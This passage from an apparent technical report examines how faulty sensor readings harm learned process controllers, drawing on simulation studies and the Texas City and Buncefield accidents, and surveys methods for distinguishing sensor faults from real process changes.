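When both readings equal $x$, the result is $(w_1 + w_2)x$. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. If the first thermocouple then reads 20 K low while the liquid is at 350 K, the models disagree:

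| Weights | Inferred temperature | Error | True temperature if a controller holds the inferred one at 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 340 K | −10 K | 360 K |
| (1, 0) | 330 K | −20 K | 370 K |
| (3, −2) | 290 K | −60 K | 410 K |

With weights of 3 and −2, the model triples any error in the first sensor's reading. It doubles an error in the second and reverses its sign, so if that thermocouple read 20 K low, the inferred temperature would be 40 K too high.

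*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-back data. Held-back records can't distinguish the models in the table, because the two thermocouples agree in those records too. More generally, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that when features are perfectly correlated, the training data can't determine which one a model should rely on without information about the conditions of use.

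The outcome may then depend on the starting weights. Standard training by gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because their inputs are identical. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (2.5, −2.5), it ends at (3, −2). Real thermocouples never agree exactly. If each has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 K, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.07 K, compared with 0.36 K for (3, −2). Training on such data therefore favours the safer weights, though only slightly if the noise is small.

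A policy can come to depend on a sensor it doesn't need. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023), a policy for a simulated walking robot was trained with noise on one sensor. It learned to ignore that sensor and still walked well. Without the noise, the same method produced a policy that was highly sensitive to the sensor. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) reports a related problem in robot arms with depth cameras. When the depth images had gaps, some policies trained on complete images did worse than a policy that had never used depth. The paper suggests that a policy learns during training how much to rely on depth, and that this reliance stays largely the same in use.

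### Impossible readings and believable ones

A reading of 273 K from the stirred reactor is implausible because the liquid would have to be at freezing point. A policy trained between 349 K and 351 K has to extrapolate from that reading and could command almost any valve opening. A range check can catch such readings. The steel-casting system accepts only readings between 50 °C and 250 °C, so it rejects the 300 °C and 0 °C readings that its failed thermocouples give.

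A believable but wrong reading, such as 350 K when the liquid is at 353 K, passes that check, and the policy responds as if the reading were correct. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small constant error in a turning-rate sensor stopped a simulated four-legged robot from walking properly in all 16 runs. A simple detector that counted unusual readings did not trigger in any of the paper's tests with faulty sensors.

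Readings can also be plausible individually but implausible together. If a sensor offset lets the liquid warm to 370 K while the thermocouple still shows 350 K, the reaction speeds up and the reactant concentration falls. The policy's inputs, which looked familiar at first, now combine a normal temperature with an unusually low concentration, and that combination may not appear anywhere in its training data.

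### Limiting the policy's sensitivity

Engineers can limit how strongly a policy responds to errors in its readings. If $\pi(o)$ is the action for reading $o$, and $\epsilon$ is the sensor's error, a sensitivity bound has the form

$$|\pi(o+\epsilon) - \pi(o)| \le L\,|\epsilon|$$

The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz bound. For the PI controller's proportional term, $L$ is 4 points per kelvin, so a 3 K error moves the valve by at most 12 points. A 20 K error could move it by 80 points, most of its range.

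The highest-score controller has no finite $L$, because a change from 349.99 K to 350.01 K switches it from heating to cooling. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, found similarly sharp boundaries in a neural network that swings up a simulated pendulum and balances it. The network pushed in opposite directions on either side of a boundary. A second network with a bound of 4 earned almost the same reward in normal operation (−157 compared with −153) and kept the pendulum upright under small, deliberately harmful measurement errors that made the first network fail. Tightening the bound to 3 made control worse, because the best policy for this task needs abrupt changes.

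Calculating the smallest valid $L$ for a large network is impractical, so engineers use an upper estimate. One common method multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer. Three layers that can each triple a signal give an estimate of 27, even if no input is tripled by all three. Barbara and colleagues found that the crudest versions of this approach restricted the network so severely that it played a simple video game badly.

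A bound on the action is also not a bound on the harm. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, connect the two for small errors. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, they prove that an error of up to $\epsilon$ at every step reduces the expected return by at most $\alpha L\epsilon$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max} L_P}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

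Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $L_r$ and $L_P$ measure how sharply the reward and the probabilities of the next state change with the current state and action. With $R_{\max} = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_P = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 100. If $L$ is 0.04 of the valve's range per kelvin, a 3 K error lowers the return by at most 12, out of a possible 100. However, the theorem is a poor fit for some plants, such as those with no randomness. These generally have no finite $L_P$, because the theorem's measure of probability counts two next temperatures as completely different even if they are 0.01 K apart.

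A low $L$ also limits the valve's response to real temperature changes, because the policy cannot distinguish them from sensor errors. With $L$ at 0.5 points per kelvin, a 20 K change in the reading moves the valve by at most 10 points, whether it comes from a sensor error or a real rise in temperature.

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how much sensor error an existing policy can tolerate while still achieving the performance a plant needs. Their method describes a sensor by the probability of each reading in each state, then searches for the largest change in those probabilities that keeps the expected return above a chosen threshold, even in the worst case. Permitting a larger change cannot improve the worst case, so the search can repeatedly halve the interval. If a change of 0.1 is acceptable and 0.2 is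 not, it tries 0.15. The method treats errors that depend only on the current state and action separately from errors that may also depend on earlier events, such as a connection that loosens after each start-up. The second group includes more possible errors, so the largest tolerable change is the same size or smaller.

### How memory helps and harms

A policy that receives only the current readings cannot compare a suspicious value with earlier ones. *The act of remembering* (2020) cites a 1994 proof that, when sensors show only part of the state, the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that uses the full history. *MEMBOT* (2025), which concerns robots with intermittent sensor data, cites several studies that also found memoryless policies inadequate. If a thermocouple shows 350 K, 351 K and 352 K at one-minute intervals and then stops sending readings,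 a policy with memory can estimate the next temperature from the trend and its own recent valve movements.

A policy with memory can also prolong the effect of a sensor error. Suppose a policy uses a running average that gives 10% weight to each new reading and 90% to the previous average. A single spike of 100 K shifts the average by 10 K, and 3.5 K of that error remains ten readings later, whereas a policy without memory would recover at the next reading. If the sensor instead has a lasting offset of 20 K, averaging reduces the initial error to 2 K, but the error grows to 13 K after ten readings.

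The memory in a neural network may not fade so predictably. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) demonstrates what it calls recurrent state contamination, in which irrelevant past inputs continue to corrupt a policy's decisions. The PI controller's integral term is also a form of memory, so a bound on sensitivity to the current reading does not limit how far a fault can move the valve over time. The frozen 345 K reading moved the valve by 20 points at once, as the bound of 4 points per kelvin allows, but by 40 points after ten minutes.

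Partial observation can also leave a control loop fragile even when its memory works as intended. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple example to show that reinforcement learning from partial observations can produce a controller with a poor robustness margin, so a small change in the plant could make the loop unstable. A gain error in a sensor can also destabilize the loop. If the reading changes by 1.1 K for each true kelvin, the controller responds 10% more strongly than its designers intended. Venkataraman and Seiler propose adding perturbations during training to widen the margin, at some loss of performance.

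## How much harm have faulty sensors done in experiments and in real plants?

In published tests, the harm ranges from a forecast error a few per cent larger than usual to a building zone that spent most of its time outside its comfort limits. Most of these figures come from simulations, and each team corrupted its sensor readings differently. The best evidence from real plants comes from official investigations of two 2005 disasters. In both, false level readings misled the people in charge, but neither involved a learned controller.

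### False temperatures in a simulated building

Xu and colleagues' 2021 study of a simulated four-zone building in August weather gives the clearest numbers for a learned controller. The controller's reward favoured low energy cost and temperatures between 19 °C and 24 °C.

Every simulated minute, each sensor had a fixed probability of reporting a random number between 10 °C and 40 °C instead of the true temperature. The controller acted only every 15 minutes, so a false reading when it acted affected the airflow until its next decision. If the four sensors fail independently, 34% of decisions use at least one false reading when the fault probability is 0.1. When it is 0.8, only about one decision in 600 uses four true readings.

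Zone 2 was outside the comfort limits 0.37% of the time without faults and 59.56% of the time at a fault probability of 0.8. The energy cost fell 27%, from 258 to 188 on the paper's scale, presumably because the controller cooled the building less. An owner who looked only at the energy bill would have thought the controller had improved.

The published version of the study uses slightly warmer comfort limits, 20 °C to 24.4 °C. In that version, Xu and colleagues report that zone 2's time outside the limits rose from 0.12% to 40.79% and zone 4's from 0.43% to 50.42%, while energy cost fell by 28%. The pattern is the same in both versions. However, the limits are part of the controller's reward, so the two versions tested different controllers as well as different limits.

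False readings did much less harm in a building with a single zone. In the earlier version, its time outside the limits rose from 0.08% to 11.19%. One likely reason is that it had no other zones whose false readings could disturb its airflow.

### A predictor and a selector

To remedy this, Xu and colleagues placed two more neural networks between the sensors and the controller. The first, the predictor, estimates each zone's current temperature from the previous 20 minutes of readings, outdoor temperatures and airflows. The second, the selector, receives the same history, the new reading and the predictor's estimate, and passes either the reading or the estimate to the controller.

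Suppose a zone has been at about 23 °C for 20 minutes and the next reading is 37 °C, while the predictor estimates 23.1 °C. A room is very unlikely to warm by 14 K in a minute, so a well-trained selector outputs the estimate. If the next reading is 23.2 °C, the selector can output the reading and avoid the predictor's errors.

The predictor learned from eight days of simulated operation under a simple on-off controller. In a real building, this would mean assuming the sensors work properly for the first few days. The team falsified 10% of the readings in the predictor's training inputs because early trials had shown that a few false readings improved its estimates and many made them worse. The selector learned from pairs of temperatures. In some pairs one temperature was true, and in others both were false and the correct choice was the one closer to the true temperature.

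The table gives the results for zone 2 in the earlier version of the study.

| Fault probability | Time outside limits | Energy cost | Time outside limits, with remedy | Energy cost, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% | 258 | 0.34% | 259 |
| 0.1 | 6.27% | 246 | 0.32% | 259 |
| 0.2 | 16.3% | 235 | 0.38% | 266 |
| 0.4 | 30.6% | 221 | 0.13% | 302 |
| 0.6 | 50.7% | 198 | 0.02% | 323 |
| 0.8 | 59.56% | 188 | 0.11% | 321 |

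The remedy kept zone 2 comfortable even when four out of five readings were false. Zone 4 did less well, at 4.06%, and in the published version the worst zone reached 8.91%. At a fault probability of 0.8, the protected building cost 24% more to run than it did without faults, which suggests that it cooled the zones more than necessary. In the single-zone building, the increase was 8%.

The remedy worked less well when false readings came in unbroken runs. In one test, every minute had a 10% chance of starting a five-minute fault, which makes roughly 40% of readings false. In the published version, the unprotected controller did about as badly in this test as with 40% isolated false readings, with zone 2 outside the limits 20.58% of the time in both. With the remedy, zone 2 was never outside the limits under isolated faults, but was outside them 5.32% of the time under five-minute faults.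 The predictor depends on recent readings, so several false ones in a row leave it with fewer correct readings to use.

Slow drift would probably be harder still, but the study did not test it. If a sensor has gradually come to read 3 K low, all 20 minutes of readings in the predictor's history are about 3 K low too. The predictor's estimate would then be off by about as much as the new reading, and the selector would have no accurate value to choose. The selector was also trained on the same kind of random false temperatures used in the tests. Yet offsets and drift are common in practice. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which these faults accounted for more than a quarter of all faults in units that regulate the airflow to parts of a building.

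The study measured comfort, which is a poor guide to safety. Its main measure, the percentage of time outside the limits, is the same for a zone held at 25 °C as for one held at 35 °C. In the stirred reactor, with limits of 348 K and 352 K, this measure would be 0% for a sensor offset that keeps the liquid at 351.9 K and 100% for one that keeps it at 352.1 K, although the danger is almost the same.

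### Noise in a simulated flow

Much smaller errors also did serious damage in a simulation reported in *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations* (Gallagher and Guglielmi, 2026). The controller regulates the flow of a fluid in a square box by changing the speed of the lid, which drags the fluid along. A neural network compresses readings of the fluid's velocity at 441 points into 256 numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers estimates the fluid's kinetic energy. The controller predicts the effects of hundreds of possible sequences of lid speeds and favours those that bring the estimated energy closest to a target.

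With accurate readings, the energy was 2.7% away from the target on average. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 15% of the typical recent velocity raised the error to between 46% and 64%. When 5% to 25% of the points were missing, the error was between 60% and 85%. In every test with faulty readings, the controller did worse than keeping the lid at a constant reference speed without sensors, which gave an error of 37.7%.

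Gallagher and Guglielmi attribute the failure to the weighted sum, which they had fitted only to clean data. Noise shifts the 256 numbers into combinations that the fit did not cover. The compressing network had often trained on flows with 30% to 90% of the points hidden, but this did not protect the weighted sum, which the team added afterwards.

The same network performed better with noisy readings when the controller's goal was to match a target flow. The controller compared the 256 numbers directly with those for the target and did not estimate the energy. Its velocity error rose almost fourfold, from 0.022 with clean readings to 0.082 at the highest noise level, but control remained usable in most of the tests. The damage therefore depended on how the controller used the readings as well as on the noise. Each result is an average over only ten runs.

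### Missing readings at a wastewater plant

Sensor outages did far less harm to a model built from real plant data. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) uses two years of records from the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen. Its model forecasts ammonium, nitrate, oxygen and two other quantities over about 33 hours for a given plan of control actions. Operators can use it to compare plans, but it does not control the plant.

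To imitate an outage, the team hid some of the 512 time steps of recent readings that the model uses to make a forecast. Hiding ammonium for the last 60 steps increased the ammonium error by 2.2%. Hiding four quantities for the last 360 steps increased the ammonium error by 6.3% and the nitrate error by 9.6%, the largest increase in the tests. The model's usual ammonium error is about 0.82 mg/L, so a 6.3% increase would add only 0.05 mg/L. These results come from 64 stretches of data. The team did not test readings that were present but wrong.

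A model that tolerates outages may still be a poor basis for choosing actions. When Simethy and colleagues raised the planned oxygen setpoint by 0.2 mg/L in one test, the model predicted 1.4 mg/L more ammonium after 300 steps, although extra oxygen normally helps bacteria remove ammonium. They point out that the plant's alternating treatment phases complicate the effect, and that the model learned associations from ordinary operation, not proven effects. If the plant adds air when ammonium is high, that feedback in the records could also explain the result.

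### A penicillin controller with faults

A penicillin controller from 2025 seemed to cope well with faults in a lenient test. Simethy, Bauer and colleagues, in *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, trained it without disturbances in a simulator of an industrial fermenter. It uses nine measurements to set six quantities, including the flows of sugar and air. The training method limits how much information the controller can take from its measurements and encourages it to rely on its own predictions. This should make it less sensitive to a bad reading, but the team did not test a controller without the limit under the same faults.

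The team tested the controller on 26 unseen scenarios that varied the starting concentration of one ingredient and involved no sensor faults. Every batch yielded more than the required minimum of 2,000 kg. The simulator can also imitate sensor malfunctions and problems with stirring and aeration. In separate tests, the team introduced faults recorded in a real process, first individually and then all at once. The yield fell but stayed above the minimum, and the batch with all the faults ran to the end without breaking any limits.

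The best version of the controller had produced 4,961 kg in an earlier comparison, so its yield could fall by 60% and still pass. In one test without the added faults, unfamiliar starting conditions caused a more obvious failure, and the batch ended early because the mixture became too viscous. The same controller completed the batch when it acted every two hours instead of every hour. The team thinks the longer interval helped because the process responds slowly, and the effects of each action had time to appear in the measurements before the next one.

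### Why the results differ so much

| System | Problem with the readings | Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building controller | Random false temperatures | Time outside comfort limits | From 0.37% to 59.56% |
| Fluid controller | Noise of 5% to 15% | Distance from target energy | From 2.7% to 46–64% |
| Wastewater model | Recent readings missing | Forecast error | At most 9.6% higher |
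| Penicillin controller | Several process faults at once | Yield of at least 2,000 kg | Passed |

The percentages measure different things. The building's 59.56% is a share of time, while the wastewater model's 9.6% is an increase in an existing error. The penicillin test had a pass mark so low that a large loss would not have counted as a failure.

The harm also depends on what information the software receives about the fault. The wastewater model receives a marker for every gap, along with the time since the last reading, so it can give more weight to other evidence. The building controller received a false 37 °C just as it would a true one. The wastewater model also learned to forecast with gaps during training, because about 43% of the values in its records were already missing, whereas the weighted sum in the fluid controller had been trained without noise.

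A controller can also compound an error in a way that a forecast with a fixed plan cannot. When a false reading makes the building controller reduce the airflow, the room warms up, and the controller makes its next decision with the room already warmer. The wastewater tests used the same plan of control actions with and without the outage, so the missing readings could affect only the model's estimate of the starting conditions. The plan still guided the rest of the forecast.

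These experiments therefore don't give a typical figure for the harm a faulty sensor does. To get one for a particular plant, an engineer would have to test the faults its sensors actually develop, with the controller in the loop, and measure how close the plant comes to danger. None of the four studies did all of this.

### Texas City, March 2005

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City. Operators overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower, which separated light from heavy hydrocarbons, while its level indicator showed the level falling.

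On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted the tower after maintenance. The start-up procedure required them to use a level control valve to send liquid from the tower to storage. An operator closed this valve, and for more than three hours flammable liquid flowed into the tower while none flowed out.

Shortly before noon, the liquid was about 30 metres deep, roughly fifteen times its normal level, but the miscalibrated level instrument showed 2.64 metres and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not go off, and the tower had no other level indication or automatic safety device. In principle, the operators could have worked out that the tower was filling, because liquid was flowing in and none was flowing out, but the control-room display did not make this imbalance clear.

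The liquid overflowed into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to three relief valves, 45 metres below. As the pipe filled, the pressure at the bottom rose from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch and the valves opened. For six minutes they released liquid into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of flammable vapour. An idling diesel truck probably ignited it. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

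BP's Texas City refinery had started the unit despite earlier reports that the level indicator, a sight glass for checking the level by eye and a pressure control valve were faulty. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* that the tower's faulty instruments were reason enough not to start it.

The final report also identifies problems besides the instruments. The operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and critical information had not passed clearly from one shift to the next. The board also criticised years of cost-cutting. All the deaths occurred in or near office trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

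### Buncefield, December 2005

A gauge at the Buncefield oil depot north of London stopped moving while a tank filled with petrol, according to *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, 10 December | A delivery of petrol to Tank 912 begins |
| 03:05, 11 December | The level reading freezes while the tank continues to fill |
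| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

The tank could hold 6 million litres, and petrol flowed in at 550,000 litres per hour for much of the night. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres would have entered between the gauge freezing and the tank overflowing, nearly a quarter of its capacity. Shortly before the explosion, the flow increased to 900,000 litres per hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

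The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. Tank 912 had three, set at different levels, but all of them used the same gauge. Once the gauge's reading froze below the lowest alarm level, none of them could go off.

A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded another alarm. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The company that installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch could not work.

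More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the explosion. The vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in a contractor, who never properly identified the cause. Most of these faults did no serious harm, which probably made the gauge seem less dangerous than it was. For the disaster to happen, the gauge had to stick while a delivery continued and the switch was disabled.

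### What carries over to learned controllers

The accidents show that a false reading can hide a dangerous condition for hours. People made the critical decisions at both sites, so the accidents are not evidence about how learned controllers perform.

A basic automatic controller might have prevented the overfilling at Texas City. The tower's normal level was about 2 metres, and a PI controller with that setpoint would have opened the valve to storage even at the false reading of 2.64 metres. At Buncefield, automatic control based on the faulty gauge there would not have helped, because the gauge never reached the reading at which a controller would have stopped the delivery.

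A learned policy could have done worse than the PI controller at Texas City. Most earlier start-ups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower, so a policy trained to copy the operators from records of those start-ups could have learned to overfill the tower as part of a normal start-up.

A learned controller's inputs can fail together, as Buncefield's three alarms did. Suppose the controller receives a tank's level, its average over the past hour and its rate of change. All three come from the same gauge, so if it freezes while the tank is filling, they are soon wrong. The level and its average settle at the same wrong value, and the rate of change is zero, as it would be in a tank that is not filling.

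Other causes apply less directly to a learned controller, which does not get tired or misunderstand a colleague at the end of a shift. But it has no information beyond its inputs. At Buncefield, tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapour cloud and alerted staff while the level gauge still showed no problem.

### Why public incident records reveal little

Even if faulty sensors cause learned controllers to fail, the public record probably contains few cases, because few plants let a learned policy act directly on a process and disasters are rare in any plant. If a false reading caused a disaster once in every 1,000 years of plant operation, ten plants with learned controllers would average one such disaster per century.

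Companies often don't record less serious failures, even internally. Buncefield had an electronic defect log, but staff did not enter the gauge's 14 failures in it, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge had stuck. At Texas City, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated them. The public learned the details only because the later explosions led to official investigations.

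A learned controller's mistake could be even harder to identify afterwards. If a thermocouple with an offset spoils a batch in the stirred reactor, the historian may still show good control, and the cause will not be obvious unless someone checks the thermocouple. The absence of a known accident is therefore weak evidence that learned controllers handle faulty sensors safely.

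## Can a bad sensor be told apart from a changed process?

Suppose the stirred reactor's thermocouple, which normally shows 350 K, begins to show 353 K. Either the liquid is warmer or the thermocouple is wrong, and the reading alone isn't enough to tell which. If the liquid is warmer, the controller should cool it, and if the cause is lasting, such as a new catalyst, engineers should update the model. If the thermocouple is wrong, the controller should ignore the reading, and updating the model to match it would make an accurate model worse.

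Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, adds a third possibility, that the network or software corrupted a correct reading on its way to the controller. In that case, a technician sent to replace the sensor would find nothing wrong with it.

### What one sensor can reveal

A reading is the sum of the true value, the sensor's offset and random noise. Adding 3 K to the true value therefore changes the readings exactly as adding 3 K to the offset does. Klymenko uses this to prove that no test on one sensor's readings alone can tell the two causes apart better than chance. The same argument applies to sensor drift and a slow trend in the process.

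Knowledge of the plant can settle some cases. If the liquid can't warm by more than 1 K per minute, a jump of 3 K in one second must be a sensor fault, but a rise of 3 K over five minutes could be a fault or a real change. Klymenko tested this idea on a simulated tank and a simulated heated vessel. When an offset appeared suddenly and was at least five times the standard deviation of the noise, the method attributed it to the sensor in at least 97% of the cases it detected. At twice the standard deviation, it did so in only 24% of cases for the tank and 12% for the vessel.

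Some sensor faults produce readings that no real process would, such as a stuck value, a sudden increase in noise or a repeat of old readings. Using a single sensor, the method correctly identified the cause of these faults at least 99% of the time. It failed almost completely on sensor drift, as expected from the proof. Of the 207 drifts it detected, it attributed 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process.

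### Duplicate sensors and physical balances

If one thermocouple reads 350 K and a duplicate reads 353 K, at least one is wrong, but you can't tell which from those two readings alone. A third thermocouple that also reads 350 K outvotes the second. If the liquid warms by 3 K, all three readings rise together, so voting distinguishes a single faulty sensor from a change in the process.

Voting fails when sensors share a fault. Three thermocouples from the same batch, in the same hot gas, may drift by similar amounts and still give matching readings. If two drift and one stays accurate, voting rejects the accurate one. Buncefield's three level alarms all used one gauge, so comparing them would not have revealed a fault in the gauge.

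Two sensors that measure different quantities are less likely to fail in the same way. If flow meters show a net inflow of 1 m³ per hour into a tank with a floor area of 10 m², the level should rise by 0.1 m per hour. If the level gauge shows no rise, either an instrument is wrong or liquid is escaping. At Texas City, this calculation would have contradicted the falling level on the display.

When Klymenko gave the method a second signal of this kind, which measured how fast the true value was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts to the instrument. The improvement comes from drift building up steadily while random errors partly cancel. If the sensor drifts by 0.02 units per second and the rate signal has a random error of 0.05 units each second, the drift reaches 2 units after 100 seconds, while the accumulated random error is typically only 0.5.

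A constant offset in the rate signal would accumulate over time. If a flow meter reads slightly high, the calculated level moves steadily away from the true level, and an accurate level gauge appears to drift. The simulated rate signal had no such offset, so 198 of 213 is probably better than a plant could expect with ordinary flow meters.

### Observers, and a test on a pilot plant

The residual is the difference between a reading and the value a model predicts. That prediction can come from an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same valve positions and corrects its estimates with each new set of readings. Engineers can run several observers, each leaving out a different sensor. If the thermocouple is faulty, the observer that leaves it out should still predict the other readings well, while the others should do worse. *Improved sensor fault detection isolation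 and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (2017) separates the task into detection (deciding whether there is a fault), isolation (finding where it is and how large) and mitigation (reducing its effect).

*Sensor Fault Detection and Identification in a Pilot Plant Under Process Control* (Afonso, Ferreira and Castro, 1998) reports one of the few tests of this approach on real process equipment. The plant, at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, mixed hot and cold water in an 80-litre jacketed tank, with no chemical reaction. PI controllers held the level at 30 cm and the temperature at 29 °C.

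Every six seconds, software re-estimated the parameters of a model of the tank. Several of them depended on the tank's cross-section, which cannot change. When the level sensor suddenly read 33% low, the readings no longer fitted a tank of that size, and the estimates jumped. The software compared the variance of the estimates in two moving windows of 101 samples each, and raised an alarm if the ratio went beyond the usual statistical limit by a factor of five. It then compared each sensor with a Kalman filter, which weighs its model against the readings according to how uncertain each one is, and identified the sensor that disagreed as faulty.

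During a 700-minute run, the team imposed 11 faults on the level and temperature sensors. The software detected all of them, usually within two or three samples, or 12 to 18 seconds. When an unplanned problem with the water supply sharply changed the true level, the software raised no false alarm.

Afonso and colleagues imposed the faults one at a time, and each was large and sudden, between 15% and 50% of the normal value. They had chosen the window length from earlier runs on the same plant, and they selected this single run for presentation. They left slowly growing faults for later work.

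### Patterns among many sensors

Where no physical model exists, software can learn from the historian which readings normally move together. Principal component analysis, or PCA, summarises many readings with a few combinations of them, then reconstructs each reading from that summary. If $x_j$ is a scaled reading and $\hat x_j$ is its reconstruction, the squared prediction error is

$$\text{SPE} = \sum_j (x_j - \hat x_j)^2$$

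Suppose three sensor readings normally rise and fall by equal amounts, so each is reconstructed as the average of the three. If a real process change raises all three from 0 to 3, each reconstruction is also 3 and the squared prediction error (SPE) is zero. If only the first reading rises to 3, the average is 1 and the SPE is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The first sensor contributes 4 of the 6, which identifies it as the faulty one. With only two sensors, each would contribute 2.25, so the SPE would show that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

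A companion statistic, $T^2$, measures how far the readings have moved along their normal pattern. It is large when all three readings rise to 3. A high $T^2$ with a low SPE therefore suggests a real change of a familiar kind, and a high SPE suggests that the readings no longer relate to each other as they did before. But a new catalyst also changes how the readings relate, so a high SPE doesn't prove that a sensor is at fault.

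In *An Embedded Fault Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation System*, Alhamad, Abubaker and colleagues applied the method to a simulated oil fractionator, a column that separates crude oil into products. Whether the fault was an offset or a drift, the faulty measurement contributed by far the most to the squared prediction error (SPE).

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) used PCA to monitor a simulated reactor and distillation column. It set the limit for each monitoring statistic at the 99th percentile of normal operation and required three violations in a row to confirm a fault. An offset in the reactor's pressure sensor raised the squared prediction error (SPE), and the monitor confirmed a fault within one minute. The larger rise in $T^2$ came about half an hour later, after the controller had responded to the false pressure reading and changed the process.

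Finding the cause was harder than noticing the fault. Across 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, a set of fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14, and two language models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, did so in 15 and 18. All three always ranked a true fault in their top three. One common mistake was confusing the pressure-sensor offset with a restricted gas vent. When the sensor reads low, the controller closes the vent valve, so less gas leaves, much as it would through a partly blocked vent.

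PCA is also slow to detect drift. In *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), a temperature sensor in a cooling system drifted by 2.5 °C over two days. Ordinary PCA flagged only 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples (10.8%), and its fault statistic didn't stay above the limit until about the 900th. Using engineering knowledge to split the sensors into several models allowed the drift to be detected on the first day.

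An autoencoder can replace PCA where the relations between readings are nonlinear. But it can also learn to reconstruct some faulty readings well, which keeps the reconstruction error small and can hide the fault. This is more likely if the training records already contain the fault.

### False alarms and delay

A detector that reacts to every large residual also reacts to noise. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time instead. Let $z_t$ be the residual divided by its normal standard deviation. To look for readings that are too high, Klymenko computes

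$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds 8. A matching sum looks for readings that are too low. If a fault shifts the residual by 1.5 standard deviations, $g$ grows by about 1 per reading and passes 8 at the ninth.

A limit of 4 would catch the same fault at the fifth reading but raise more false alarms. If the residual is pure noise when there is no fault, and each reading is independent of the last, a limit of 4 gives one false alarm per 170 readings on average, and a limit of 8 gives one per 9,600. With a reading every minute, that is about one every three hours for a limit of 4 and one a week for a limit of 8.

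Real signals are less tidy than this. Klymenko's full method, which combines CUSUM with several other tests, had these results:

| Test data | Faults and changes detected | Cause correctly identified | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated signals | 96.3% | 91.2% | 0.22 |
| Recorded signals with added faults | 80.8% | 84.5% | 3.6 |
| Water rig with real disturbances | 32 of 33 runs | Not scored | 46 |

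On the rig, the method's median delay was 15 seconds. A simple comparison with the average of the last 300 readings took 35 seconds and raised 11 false alarms per hour. Most of the method's false alarms coincided with unlabelled level changes, so some may have been real events. Klymenko still judges that the method raises alarms too often for unattended use.

Sequential tests based on martingales limit the probability of a false alarm. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to try to distinguish new data from old. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time on average. Each correct answer multiplies a score, which starts at 1, by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so the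 score stays level on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

Thirteen correct answers in a row take the score from 1 past the limit of 100. Raising the limit to 1,000 would lower the cap on false alarms to 0.1%, but the network would then need 19 correct answers in a row. When a fault barely alters the readings, the network is right only slightly more than half the time, so the test takes much longer. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) notes that its own test may likewise need many measurements to separate similar hypotheses, even though the plant needs a quick answer.

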